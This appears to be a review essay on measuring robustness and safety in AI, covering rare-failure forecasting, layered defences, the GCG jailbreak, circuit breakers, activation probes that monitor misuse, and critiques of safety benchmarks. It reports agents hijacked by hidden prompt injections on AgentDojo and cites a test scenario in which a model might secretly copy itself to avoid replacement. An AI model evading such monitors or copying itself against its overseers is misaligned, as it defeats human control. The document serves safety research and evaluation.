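Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses in one trial may still produce harmful instructions once in 10,000 attempts. To learn more from each trial, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each request's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour, rather than recording only whether the model refused.

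They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. On a suitable scale, the growth is close to a straight line:

−log(−log p) ≈ c + d × log n,

where p is the probability for the riskiest request expected among n, and c and d are fitted constants. The researchers fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extend it. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 0.01% and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.1%. The line then predicts about 0.6% for 10,000 requests and 2% for 100,000.

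Low probabilities also add up. The chance of at least one harmful answer among n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of 100,000 requests independently has a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 63%, even though no individual request looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Low estimates are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers false confidence. For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability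 of particular words in a harmful answer, which takes less work than judging complete answers but is less realistic.

Another approach breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapt a method called multilevel splitting. It starts with a random collection of cases and scores how close each is to failure. The program discards the cases furthest from failure, copies the rest, varies the copies slightly and repeats the process with a stricter cutoff. Multiplying the share that survives each round gives the probability of failure:

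P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level).

If a tenth of cases survive each of nine rounds, the overall probability is one in a billion. Testers can estimate the fraction that survives each round with a modest sample.

Parulekar and Liu varied the model's internal signals instead of its text, because text searches often find no failure and return an estimate of zero. They studied small models with one to four layers and counted the production of a chosen token as a "failure". Their method was usually the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. An older method, which tended to overestimate, could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, so a safety auditor might reasonably prefer it.

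These techniques let a test establish several more nines of reliability, but they need a description of the inputs the system will receive. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Parulekar and Liu rely on an approximate model of how the system's internal signals normally vary. An estimated failure rate of one in a billion can therefore be correct for the assumed inputs but far too low for an attacker who searches elsewhere. KataGo's developer would not have learned about rings from such an estimate if nobody had thought to include them in the assumed inputs.

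### Raising an attacker's costs

Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that complete reliability is impossible in the real world because of adversaries, rare events and unforeseen dangers. They recommend making attacks harder, as military and computer-security organisations do. Removing even some weaknesses discourages some attacks and makes others less effective. Hendrycks and Woodside likewise object to assuming that a superintelligent attacker will exploit any flaw. Defenders may have powerful AI too, so the outcome depends on the balance between the two sides.

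A demand for perfection is a poor guide to research. By that standard, a filter that contractors can beat in 13 minutes is no better than one that takes them a year, since both can fail. The Go defences would also count as failures, even though they made some attacks much harder.

But higher costs deter an attacker only if they exceed what the attacker expects to gain. Redwood's defence doubled the time needed to find a failure, which raised the cost from about $8 to $16 at its contractors' rates. That might discourage a casual attacker, but not someone trying to cause a catastrophe. The cost can also fall sharply after the first success. Finding the ring attack took a lot of computing, but people could then repeat it by hand.

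Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents. A rare combination of fog, headlights and an unusual coat is just as likely to occur however hard it would be for an attacker to find. To reduce harm from accidents, developers need to reduce the number of inputs that cause dangerous failures or limit the damage those failures do.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend layered defences, so that one layer can catch what another misses. If three layers each stop 99% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a million gets through, which is six nines of reliability. The Go results show why the independence assumption matters. The ring attack worked on several programs from different developers, and the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer despite never having trained against it. Three filters trained in similar ways could miss the same attacks and provide little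 more protection than one.

Making attacks harder is therefore a sensible goal when attackers have limited resources and a single success does limited harm. When one failure could be irreversible, it is still useful, but we also need to know how bad the worst cases are. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar point about existential risk, arguing that people must keep adding nines of reliability because even one failure is too many.

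## What robustness research contributed besides scores

A benchmark can be worth building even if scores on it mostly follow general capability, because it may draw people to a neglected problem or lead them to tools that prove useful elsewhere. Hendrycks and Mazeika claim benefits of this kind, writing that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and "spur large community research efforts", that a field comes to treat safety concerns as normal, and that methods developed early are ready for use in a crisis. To credit the benchmarks with any of this, we need to know roughly what would have happened without them, and there is much less evidence about that than about scores.

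### Bringing researchers to safety

In comments on "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks said he wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety. He thought making systems safe required many small improvements, more than a handful of people worried about existential risk could produce. A larger field would also make safety methods cheaper, so developers would be more willing to adopt them. He believed research agendas devoted only to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would attract too few people, so he proposed problems that already affected existing systems.

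The benchmarks attracted researchers. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie built a second set of corruptions to check progress on ImageNet-C. They worked at Facebook's AI lab and had no outside funding. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still calls corruption robustness a major research focus and cites Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark.

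It is harder to show that these people came to work on safety. Hendrycks and Woodside reported in 2022 that the most cited paper on anomaly detection had somewhat more than 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. They attribute the number of people working on anomaly detection to years of community building. But adversarial robustness, which was far more popular by this rough measure, had already become popular before Hendrycks and his collaborators built their benchmarks. Citations also come from researchers who only want a better product.

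A few careers fit the claim. Andy Zou was co-first author of the PixMix paper and later co-wrote the papers on the GCG jailbreak attack and on circuit breakers, a defence for language models. Steven Basart helped build ImageNet-A and later co-led the safetywashing study. But both were already working with Hendrycks, so their careers are weak evidence about the wider field. Hendrycks had fellowships from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI risk, and from the US National Science Foundation. Neither fellowship shows that the benchmarks brought new funding to safety. Figures on jobs, workshops and grants before and after the benchmarks would be a better test, but Hendrycks and Mazeika don't offer any.

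### Making safety respectable

Hendrycks wanted to win over machine-learning researchers with interesting problems and prestige instead of philosophical arguments about alignment. He and his co-authors left the term "AGI" out of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" and only hinted at existential risk, because they expected many academics to dismiss a paper that discussed either openly.

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) groups resistance to corruption and attack, calibration, anomaly detection and consistent predictions under the heading "safety measures", a term that also appears in its subtitle. CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, accepted the paper for 2022, so safety, at least in this sense, was by then an acceptable topic at a mainstream conference.

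A reviewer could have liked the PixMix paper without thinking about catastrophic risk. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, describes PixMix and similar methods as ways to improve how image classifiers generalise. As the safety label becomes more respectable, people also have more reason to put it on ordinary capability work.

### Preparing tools early

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare AI with the early Internet, whose designers often neglected security and left later users to deal with the consequences. They cite an estimate for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They also quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around". Their main example is anomaly detection. They say that early work made its methods more mature than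 they would otherwise have been, and that regulators might one day be able to require them. They offer no comparison to support the claim about maturity, but we can at least check whether current systems use such tools.

Adversarial training has moved from images to text. Redwood Research used it on its injury filter, and Howe and colleagues used it on language models of many sizes. This is more transfer than one might have expected in 2022, when Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that little knowledge seemed to pass between the two areas. Attack methods moved too. GCG uses gradients to choose the text it adds to a harmful request, and Ren and colleagues call it a direct analogue of the PGD attack on images.

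Some newer defences act on a language model's internal signals. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a training method that redirects the signals associated with harmful answers, so that the model fails to complete those answers. The paper compares this method with a monitor that only reads the signals and stops the model when they look harmful. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, concluded that the original paper may have overestimated the defence's robustness, and saw this as part of a pattern of overly optimistic evaluations that began in computer vision. Image researchers had already written guidelines for catching such mistakes, and these may be as useful to language model researchers as any particular defence.

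AI companies have also developed monitors that read internal signals. The simplest is a linear probe, which computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of the model's internal signals, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, tests such a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of user conversations with a chatbot. They found that combining the probe with a separate classifier model improved robustness and reduced cost. The probe and the classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did, which is what layered defences need. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise concludes that probes are a useful complement to separate classifiers for detecting cyber misuse.

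These monitors catch malicious users, which is one of the jobs Hendrycks and Woodside wanted anomaly detectors to do. But an anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags anything else, while a probe learns to recognise particular kinds of misuse. A probe trained on requests for malware may miss a new kind of harm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) says that extending its probes to biological weapons would require suitable training data, a clear policy and new evaluations. Anomaly detection may have influenced this work, but the probes are a different method.

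Distribution shift, which the image benchmarks were built to study, is also a problem for the probes. The Gemini paper says that robustness to it "remains a difficult problem" for both probes and language-model classifiers.

### OOD detection in products

There is no known documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a driverless car, medical imaging system or AI service relying on an OOD detector in everyday use. This is weak evidence that no such product uses one, since companies have little reason to publish how they monitor their systems. Still, the field's most direct practical claim remains unconfirmed.

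Such detectors are useful. *The Many Faces of Robustness* mentions health workers in Thailand who found that software for detecting diabetic eye disease worked less well in the field than in the laboratory where it was tuned. A detector that flagged unfamiliar scans could help there if it didn't flag them too often.

Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of images, has a better record of practical use. The PixMix paper says that developers of driverless cars use augmented or simulated inputs, citing Tesla's 2021 AI Day among its sources. This supports the general approach but doesn't show that Tesla used a method from the safety papers.

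### Three methods and what they gained

Ren and colleagues credit AugMix, PixMix and *The Many Faces of Robustness* with making models more robust "without necessarily increasing general upstream capabilities". All three used data augmentation.

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) puts each picture through several random chains of simple operations, such as rotation, then blends the results with the original. It also penalises the network for giving different answers to different versions of the same picture. To keep the test fair, it leaves out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions. PixMix instead blends training pictures with fractals and with patterns that strongly activate parts of a neural network. DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, passes pictures through an image-processing network while randomly disturbing that network's weights and signals.

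The table shows their results on ResNet-50. The two DeepAugment rows have much lower ordinary error rates because they cover only the 200 classes in ImageNet-R.

| Method | Ordinary error | Robustness test | Robustness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 23.9% → 22.4% | ImageNet-C (mCE) | 80.6% → 68.4% |
| PixMix | 23.9% → 22.6% | ImageNet-C (mCE) | 78.2% → 65.8% |
| DeepAugment | 7.9% → 7.5% | ImageNet-R | 63.9% → 57.8% |
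| DeepAugment and AugMix | 7.9% → 8.0% | ImageNet-R | 63.9% → 53.2% |

Each method alone also made the network slightly better at its ordinary task. Only the combination in the last row meets the cautious 2022 standard, so the results of the individual methods need to be compared with ordinary gains in accuracy.

AutoAugment is a useful comparison because it was designed to raise ordinary accuracy. In the PixMix experiments, it lowered ordinary error to 22.4%, slightly better than PixMix, but lowered the mCE only to 73.8%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have obtained about a third of PixMix's gain on corrupted images. The difference was much smaller for anomaly detection, where AutoAugment raised the AUROC from 79.7% to 84.4% and PixMix raised it to 85.7%. Most of PixMix's gain on corruptions looks like differential progress, but most of its gain in anomaly detection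 on ImageNet does not.

The case for AugMix depends more on what it is compared with. Its mCE of 68.4% was almost the same as the 68.2% that Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported for ResNeXt-50, a better network with ordinary training. But a developer can use AugMix with a better network. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AugMix reduced the average error across four network designs, including a ResNeXt, from 29.0% to 12.5%.

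### Later tests of the gains

Mintun and colleagues suspected that these methods did well partly because their altered pictures looked like ImageNet-C's corruptions. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur, even if nobody has added blur to the training. The researchers therefore built a test from ten corruptions chosen to look different from ImageNet-C's.

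The methods still helped on the new test, but less. AugMix's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.9 percentage points to 5.3, and that of DeepAugment and AugMix together shrank from 17.1 to 9.4. The combination's gains were also uneven, with errors falling by 31 points on one type of noise but by only about two on a corruption called "inverse sparkles". Five other networks that didn't depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop on the new test, so the test was probably not just harder. PixMix, a later method, did well on the same corruptions, reducing error from 61.0% to 44.3%.

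*OpenOOD* (2022) compared anomaly detection methods and found that data augmentation was the most effective type. PixMix was best at separating CIFAR-10 pictures from similar but unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of 93.1%. This supports the claim that PixMix helps anomaly detection, but it doesn't show whether that benefit is separate from better classification.

Augmentation helped much less when the test images came from a different country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones. Error rates roughly doubled, and none of the augmentation methods made much difference. They concluded that none of the methods they tested consistently improved robustness.

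### Benefits to capability

The AugMix and PixMix papers present better ordinary accuracy as an advantage. The PixMix paper argues that practitioners may reject a method that makes a model noticeably worse under ideal conditions. This is a good reason to protect accuracy, but it is in tension with the later advice to avoid adding to general capability. Mintun and colleagues note that work on corruption robustness often slightly improves ordinary accuracy too.

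In these experiments, the side effect on accuracy was small. AugMix and PixMix each raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 1.5 points or less, and AutoAugment, which was developed without any safety motive, raised it by as much. AugMix's image operations came from AutoAugment. The PixMix paper cites evidence that augmentation can improve accuracy as much as making a model ten times larger, but that claim concerns augmentation in general, which capability researchers were already developing.

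The PixMix team also gave up some accuracy to gain robustness. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, blending in ordinary photographs gave 19.6% error on uncorrupted pictures, compared with 20.3% for the fractals and patterns the team chose. But on corrupted pictures, error was 34.5% with the photographs and 30.5% with the fractals and patterns.

Pretraining and self-supervised learning have had far larger effects on capability, but other researchers were already using both. At most, the 2019 robustness papers gave developers another reason to use them.

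The benchmarks may have helped capability research indirectly, by giving researchers more results to advertise. For example, the shifted test sets made CLIP's advantage easy to see, and Ren and colleagues cite the paper that introduced CLIP for the drift away from accuracy-adjusted measures.

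## How to measure robustness gains that matter for safety

Researchers could already adjust robustness scores for accuracy in 2019, but many later papers omitted the adjustment. A better measure would be harder to misuse. It would also have to relate to accidents, because a score adjusted for accuracy can still be unrelated to them.

### Five requirements

The weaknesses of existing benchmarks suggest what such a measure would need:

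1. It isolates the gain beyond the capability trend, which is how Hendrycks and Mazeika define differential progress.
2. Nobody can raise it much by training a larger network. ImageNet-A fails here, because ordinary accuracy almost completely determines the ranking.
3. It names the hazard it stands for. Mixup made a network better on corrupted pictures and worse at noticing unfamiliar ones, so a claim of better "robustness" leaves open which danger has shrunk.
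4. It comes with the method's effect on capability, so that readers can spot a gain bought with lower accuracy.
5. It covers rare or adversarial failures. Redwood's two injury classifiers did equally well in a random test, although one took twice as long to defeat.

Isolating the gain and resisting scale are different requirements. A careful team can isolate a gain on almost any benchmark by choosing the right comparison. Resistance to scale matters when the team using the benchmark is careless or self-interested and might not choose that comparison.

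### Comparing methods on one model

The simplest control is to keep the same network and change only the method, as in the AugMix and PixMix experiments with ResNet-50. Many OOD detectors leave even the trained classifier unchanged.

Either way, the result holds only for the network tested. Several leading detectors work best on the original ResNet-50, the network researchers used to develop them, so a convincing comparison needs networks of several sizes, trained with several recipes.

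This control also depends on researchers choosing to use it. Ren and colleagues call such practices norms and distrust them because people can easily ignore them in later work, especially once a benchmark is popular and a larger network would raise the score, so they prefer metrics that control for capability by design.

Their distrust is most justified for leaderboards and company announcements. Reviewers of a research paper can insist on a comparison with the same network.

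### Subtracting a fitted trend

Another control is to measure effective robustness, which is a model's score minus the score predicted from its capability. This works even for models that weren't trained side by side.

Suppose a team has a new training method for detecting unfamiliar images. It first tests eight ordinary classifiers, with these invented results:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
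| Accuracy (%) | 66 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 80 |
| AUROC (%) | 73.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 81.0 |
| Difference from trend | 0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | +1.0 |

To find the slope, multiply each classifier's distance from the average accuracy (73%) by its distance from the average AUROC (76.5%), add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared accuracy distances. This gives 84 ÷ 168, or 0.5, and the trend is

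AUROC = 40 + 0.5 × accuracy.

The squared differences from the trend add up to 5. Dividing by 6 (eight classifiers minus the two numbers fitted) and taking the square root gives a typical scatter of 0.91 points.

The team now applies its method to the classifier with 74% accuracy. Accuracy rises to 75% and AUROC rises from 77.5% to 80.5%. The trend predicts 77.5% at the new accuracy, so the residual, the part that the trend leaves unexplained, is 3.0 points. Its 95% interval is

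3.0 ± 2.45 × 0.91 × √(1 + 1/8 + (75 − 73)² ÷ 168) = 3.0 ± 2.4,

where 2.45 is the standard multiplier for a sample this small. The model is above the trend, but by anything from 0.6 to 5.4 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the scatter of ordinary classifiers around the line, which has nothing to do with the new method.

The team can do better by combining the two controls. The classifier was already half a point above the trend before the team changed anything. Comparing it with itself removes that head start:

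excess gain = 3.0 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 points.

Suppose the team trains five pairs of networks, with and without the method, and finds AUROC gains of 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 points, with accuracy rising by one point each time. The excess gain is then about 2.5 ± 0.4 points. A full report would include both this figure and the one-point rise in accuracy. The excess gain means that the method makes differential progress, but the rise in accuracy means that it fails the more cautious 2022 standard of adding nothing to capability.

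A fitted trend is least reliable beyond the range of the data, where developers most need it. For a new model with 90% accuracy, the interval around the prediction widens to ±3.8 points, even if the trend remains linear up to that accuracy. The formula also treats the classifiers as independent, although models from one developer tend to resemble each other. Wang and colleagues found a 72% correlation between two tests of harmful compliance after adjusting for capability. When they allowed for the resemblance between models, the interval around that correlation ran from 17% to 97%.

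### Building the control into the metric

The Brier score shows how a metric can include its own control. Take all the answers to which a model gives confidence c, and let a be the share of them that are right. The squared gap is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, so the average is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = a − 2ac + c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a).

Averaging over all confidence levels splits the score in two:

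Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a).

The first part is calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches the success rate. Its square root is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. The second part, refinement, depends only on how often the answers at each confidence level are right. It generally shrinks as accuracy rises, which is why the whole score follows accuracy.

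Ren and colleagues measured how closely each metric follows accuracy across models:

| Metric | Chat models, MMLU questions | Image classifiers, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

The results changed little with other sets of questions. RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Training models to chat had apparently made their confidence less trustworthy.

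Dropping the refinement term loses useful information, because refinement also improves when a model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. The first always reports 80% confidence. The second reports 100% confidence on 60% of the questions and gets them all right, then reports 50% confidence on the rest and gets half of them right. Both have zero calibration error, but only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. Its refinement term is 0.10, against 0.16 for the first. A developer who wants this information without the Brier score's dependence on accuracy could report calibration error together with an AUROC for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

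Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, report both, among twelve metrics for AI agents. They measure robustness as a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under disturbance ÷ ordinary accuracy, capped at one.

The disturbances include reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. The score is an agent's accuracy with disturbances divided by its accuracy without them, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, and so does one that falls from 40% to 30%. As with relative corruption error, an agent can score perfectly by doing equally badly in both conditions. The consistency metric has the same problem. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)², so one that always fails gets the same perfect score of 1 as one that always succeeds. Both metrics need to be reported with ordinary accuracy.

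Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly, despite large gains in accuracy. Prompt wording still strongly affected some models, but most handled tool failures well. The overall reliability score partly depends on accuracy because a third of it is a Brier score. This should have made reliability rise with accuracy, which makes the small improvement more striking.

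They leave the severity of rule violations out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average. They also leave out deliberate attacks, and they acknowledge that their ways of separating reliability from capability are partly subjective.

### How existing metrics compare

None of the main metrics meets all five requirements. The verdicts below are judgements, and some depend on how researchers use the metric.

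| Metric | Isolates gain beyond trend | Resists scale | Names a hazard | Reports capability cost | Covers rare or adversarial failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A accuracy | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mean corruption error | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Relative corruption error | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Effective robustness | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| AUROC for unfamiliar images | If the classifier is fixed | No | Partly | No | Partly |
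| Accuracy under AutoAttack | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes, on RobustBench | Yes |
| Brier score | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| RMS calibration error | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Agent reliability metrics | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Accuracy under AutoAttack comes closest to measuring the robustness gains that matter for safety. Its main weakness is that it tests resistance to changes too small to notice, and few real attackers need to keep their changes invisible. Jailbreak tests cover a clearer danger, but a model can also pass them because it is incompetent or overly cautious.

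### Reviews of safety benchmarks in 2026

These gaps are common well beyond robustness. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers already knew and had defined in advance, and 89% used a fixed set of data. Only five covered well-documented machine-learning problems that safety tests usually overlook. The review includes distribution shift and OOD detection among these problems, so later safety tests have rarely covered what the 2018–2022 robustness benchmarks addressed.

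The review also found that 79% of benchmarks reduced safety to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. This distinction matters for agents because most of their failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, according to the 2026 review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*.

Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku and the frequency of each request type in WildChat:

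| Type of request | Refused | Share of queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column is calculated from the paper's formula and figures. The paper prints 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which do not follow from the formula. The failure rate for sexual content is seven times that for self-harm, but the expected number of unrefused requests is about 800 times as high. This number still doesn't measure harm, because one bad answer about self-harm may be far worse than many about sex. Past frequencies are also of little use for predicting what an attacker who adapts will do.

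In a trial benchmark on mental-health advice for American teenagers, Yu and colleagues included the severity of potential harm. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of suicide-attempt scenarios. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate depends on rough assumptions about use, but it shows that models with the same score can pose very different total risks.

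*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks. None focused mainly on robustness, meaning consistent behaviour when someone rewords a task or an early error spreads through a plan. Twenty-four measured safety without measuring usefulness, so they could not distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses to do anything.

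They also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 for perfect agreement. The four rankings scored 0.10, below the 0.25 that random rankings would average. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models when users asked for harmful tasks, but hidden instructions hijacked them every time on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 was the least safe with harmful requests but the safest on AgentDojo.

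The low agreement is partly an artefact. Ten of the 12 models had a failure rate of exactly zero on InjecAgent, another test of hidden instructions, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. Obeying a malicious user and obeying a malicious web page are also different failures, so the remaining disagreement doesn't show that any benchmark is faulty. A developer should therefore say which failure a model is less prone to instead of claiming that the model is "safer".

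Li and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal usefulness, reporting each benchmark's correlation with capability, repeating runs, and testing at least five rewordings of each case. These proposals would make it harder to present excessive caution, or a larger model, as a safety gain.

Recent benchmarks still differ in how far scale helps. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores models on human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the average harm score, where higher is safer. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, models that followed instructions better were generally safer. *LPS-Bench* leaves out runs that the agent failed to complete, so weak models don't score as safe just because they failed at a harmful task. That correction is sensible, but it may also strengthen the link between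 safety and capability.

### Low correlation without value

A metric may still measure nothing of value even if scale can't improve scores on it. Scores from a random number generator, for example, would be uncorrelated with capability but useless.

Noise alone can make a capability test look like a separate safety test. If a benchmark's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that would recur in a repeat test, then roughly

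observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

assuming that capability is measured accurately. With a true correlation of 80% and a reliability of 25%, the observed correlation is 40%, the level below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low. Designers who are rewarded for low correlations could get them by writing bad questions, so they should also report how well the results repeat.

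A repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a language model's good answers on a questionnaire need not predict good behaviour when it works as an agent, although they call their evidence preliminary. The tests they criticise describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. For example, a test might tell the model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would have to piece the same facts together from emails, chat messages and files, and could then act instead of choosing an answer from a list.

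One of the tests they criticise is MACHIAVELLI, which uses text adventure games to measure harmful and power-seeking choices. Ren and colleagues found that its scores had a −49.9% correlation with general capabilities, and suggested that this low correlation could help in designing better tests of honesty. The low correlation makes it hard to pass off gains from scale as safety progress on MACHIAVELLI, but only observing agents in realistic settings can show whether its scores predict what an agent would do outside a game.
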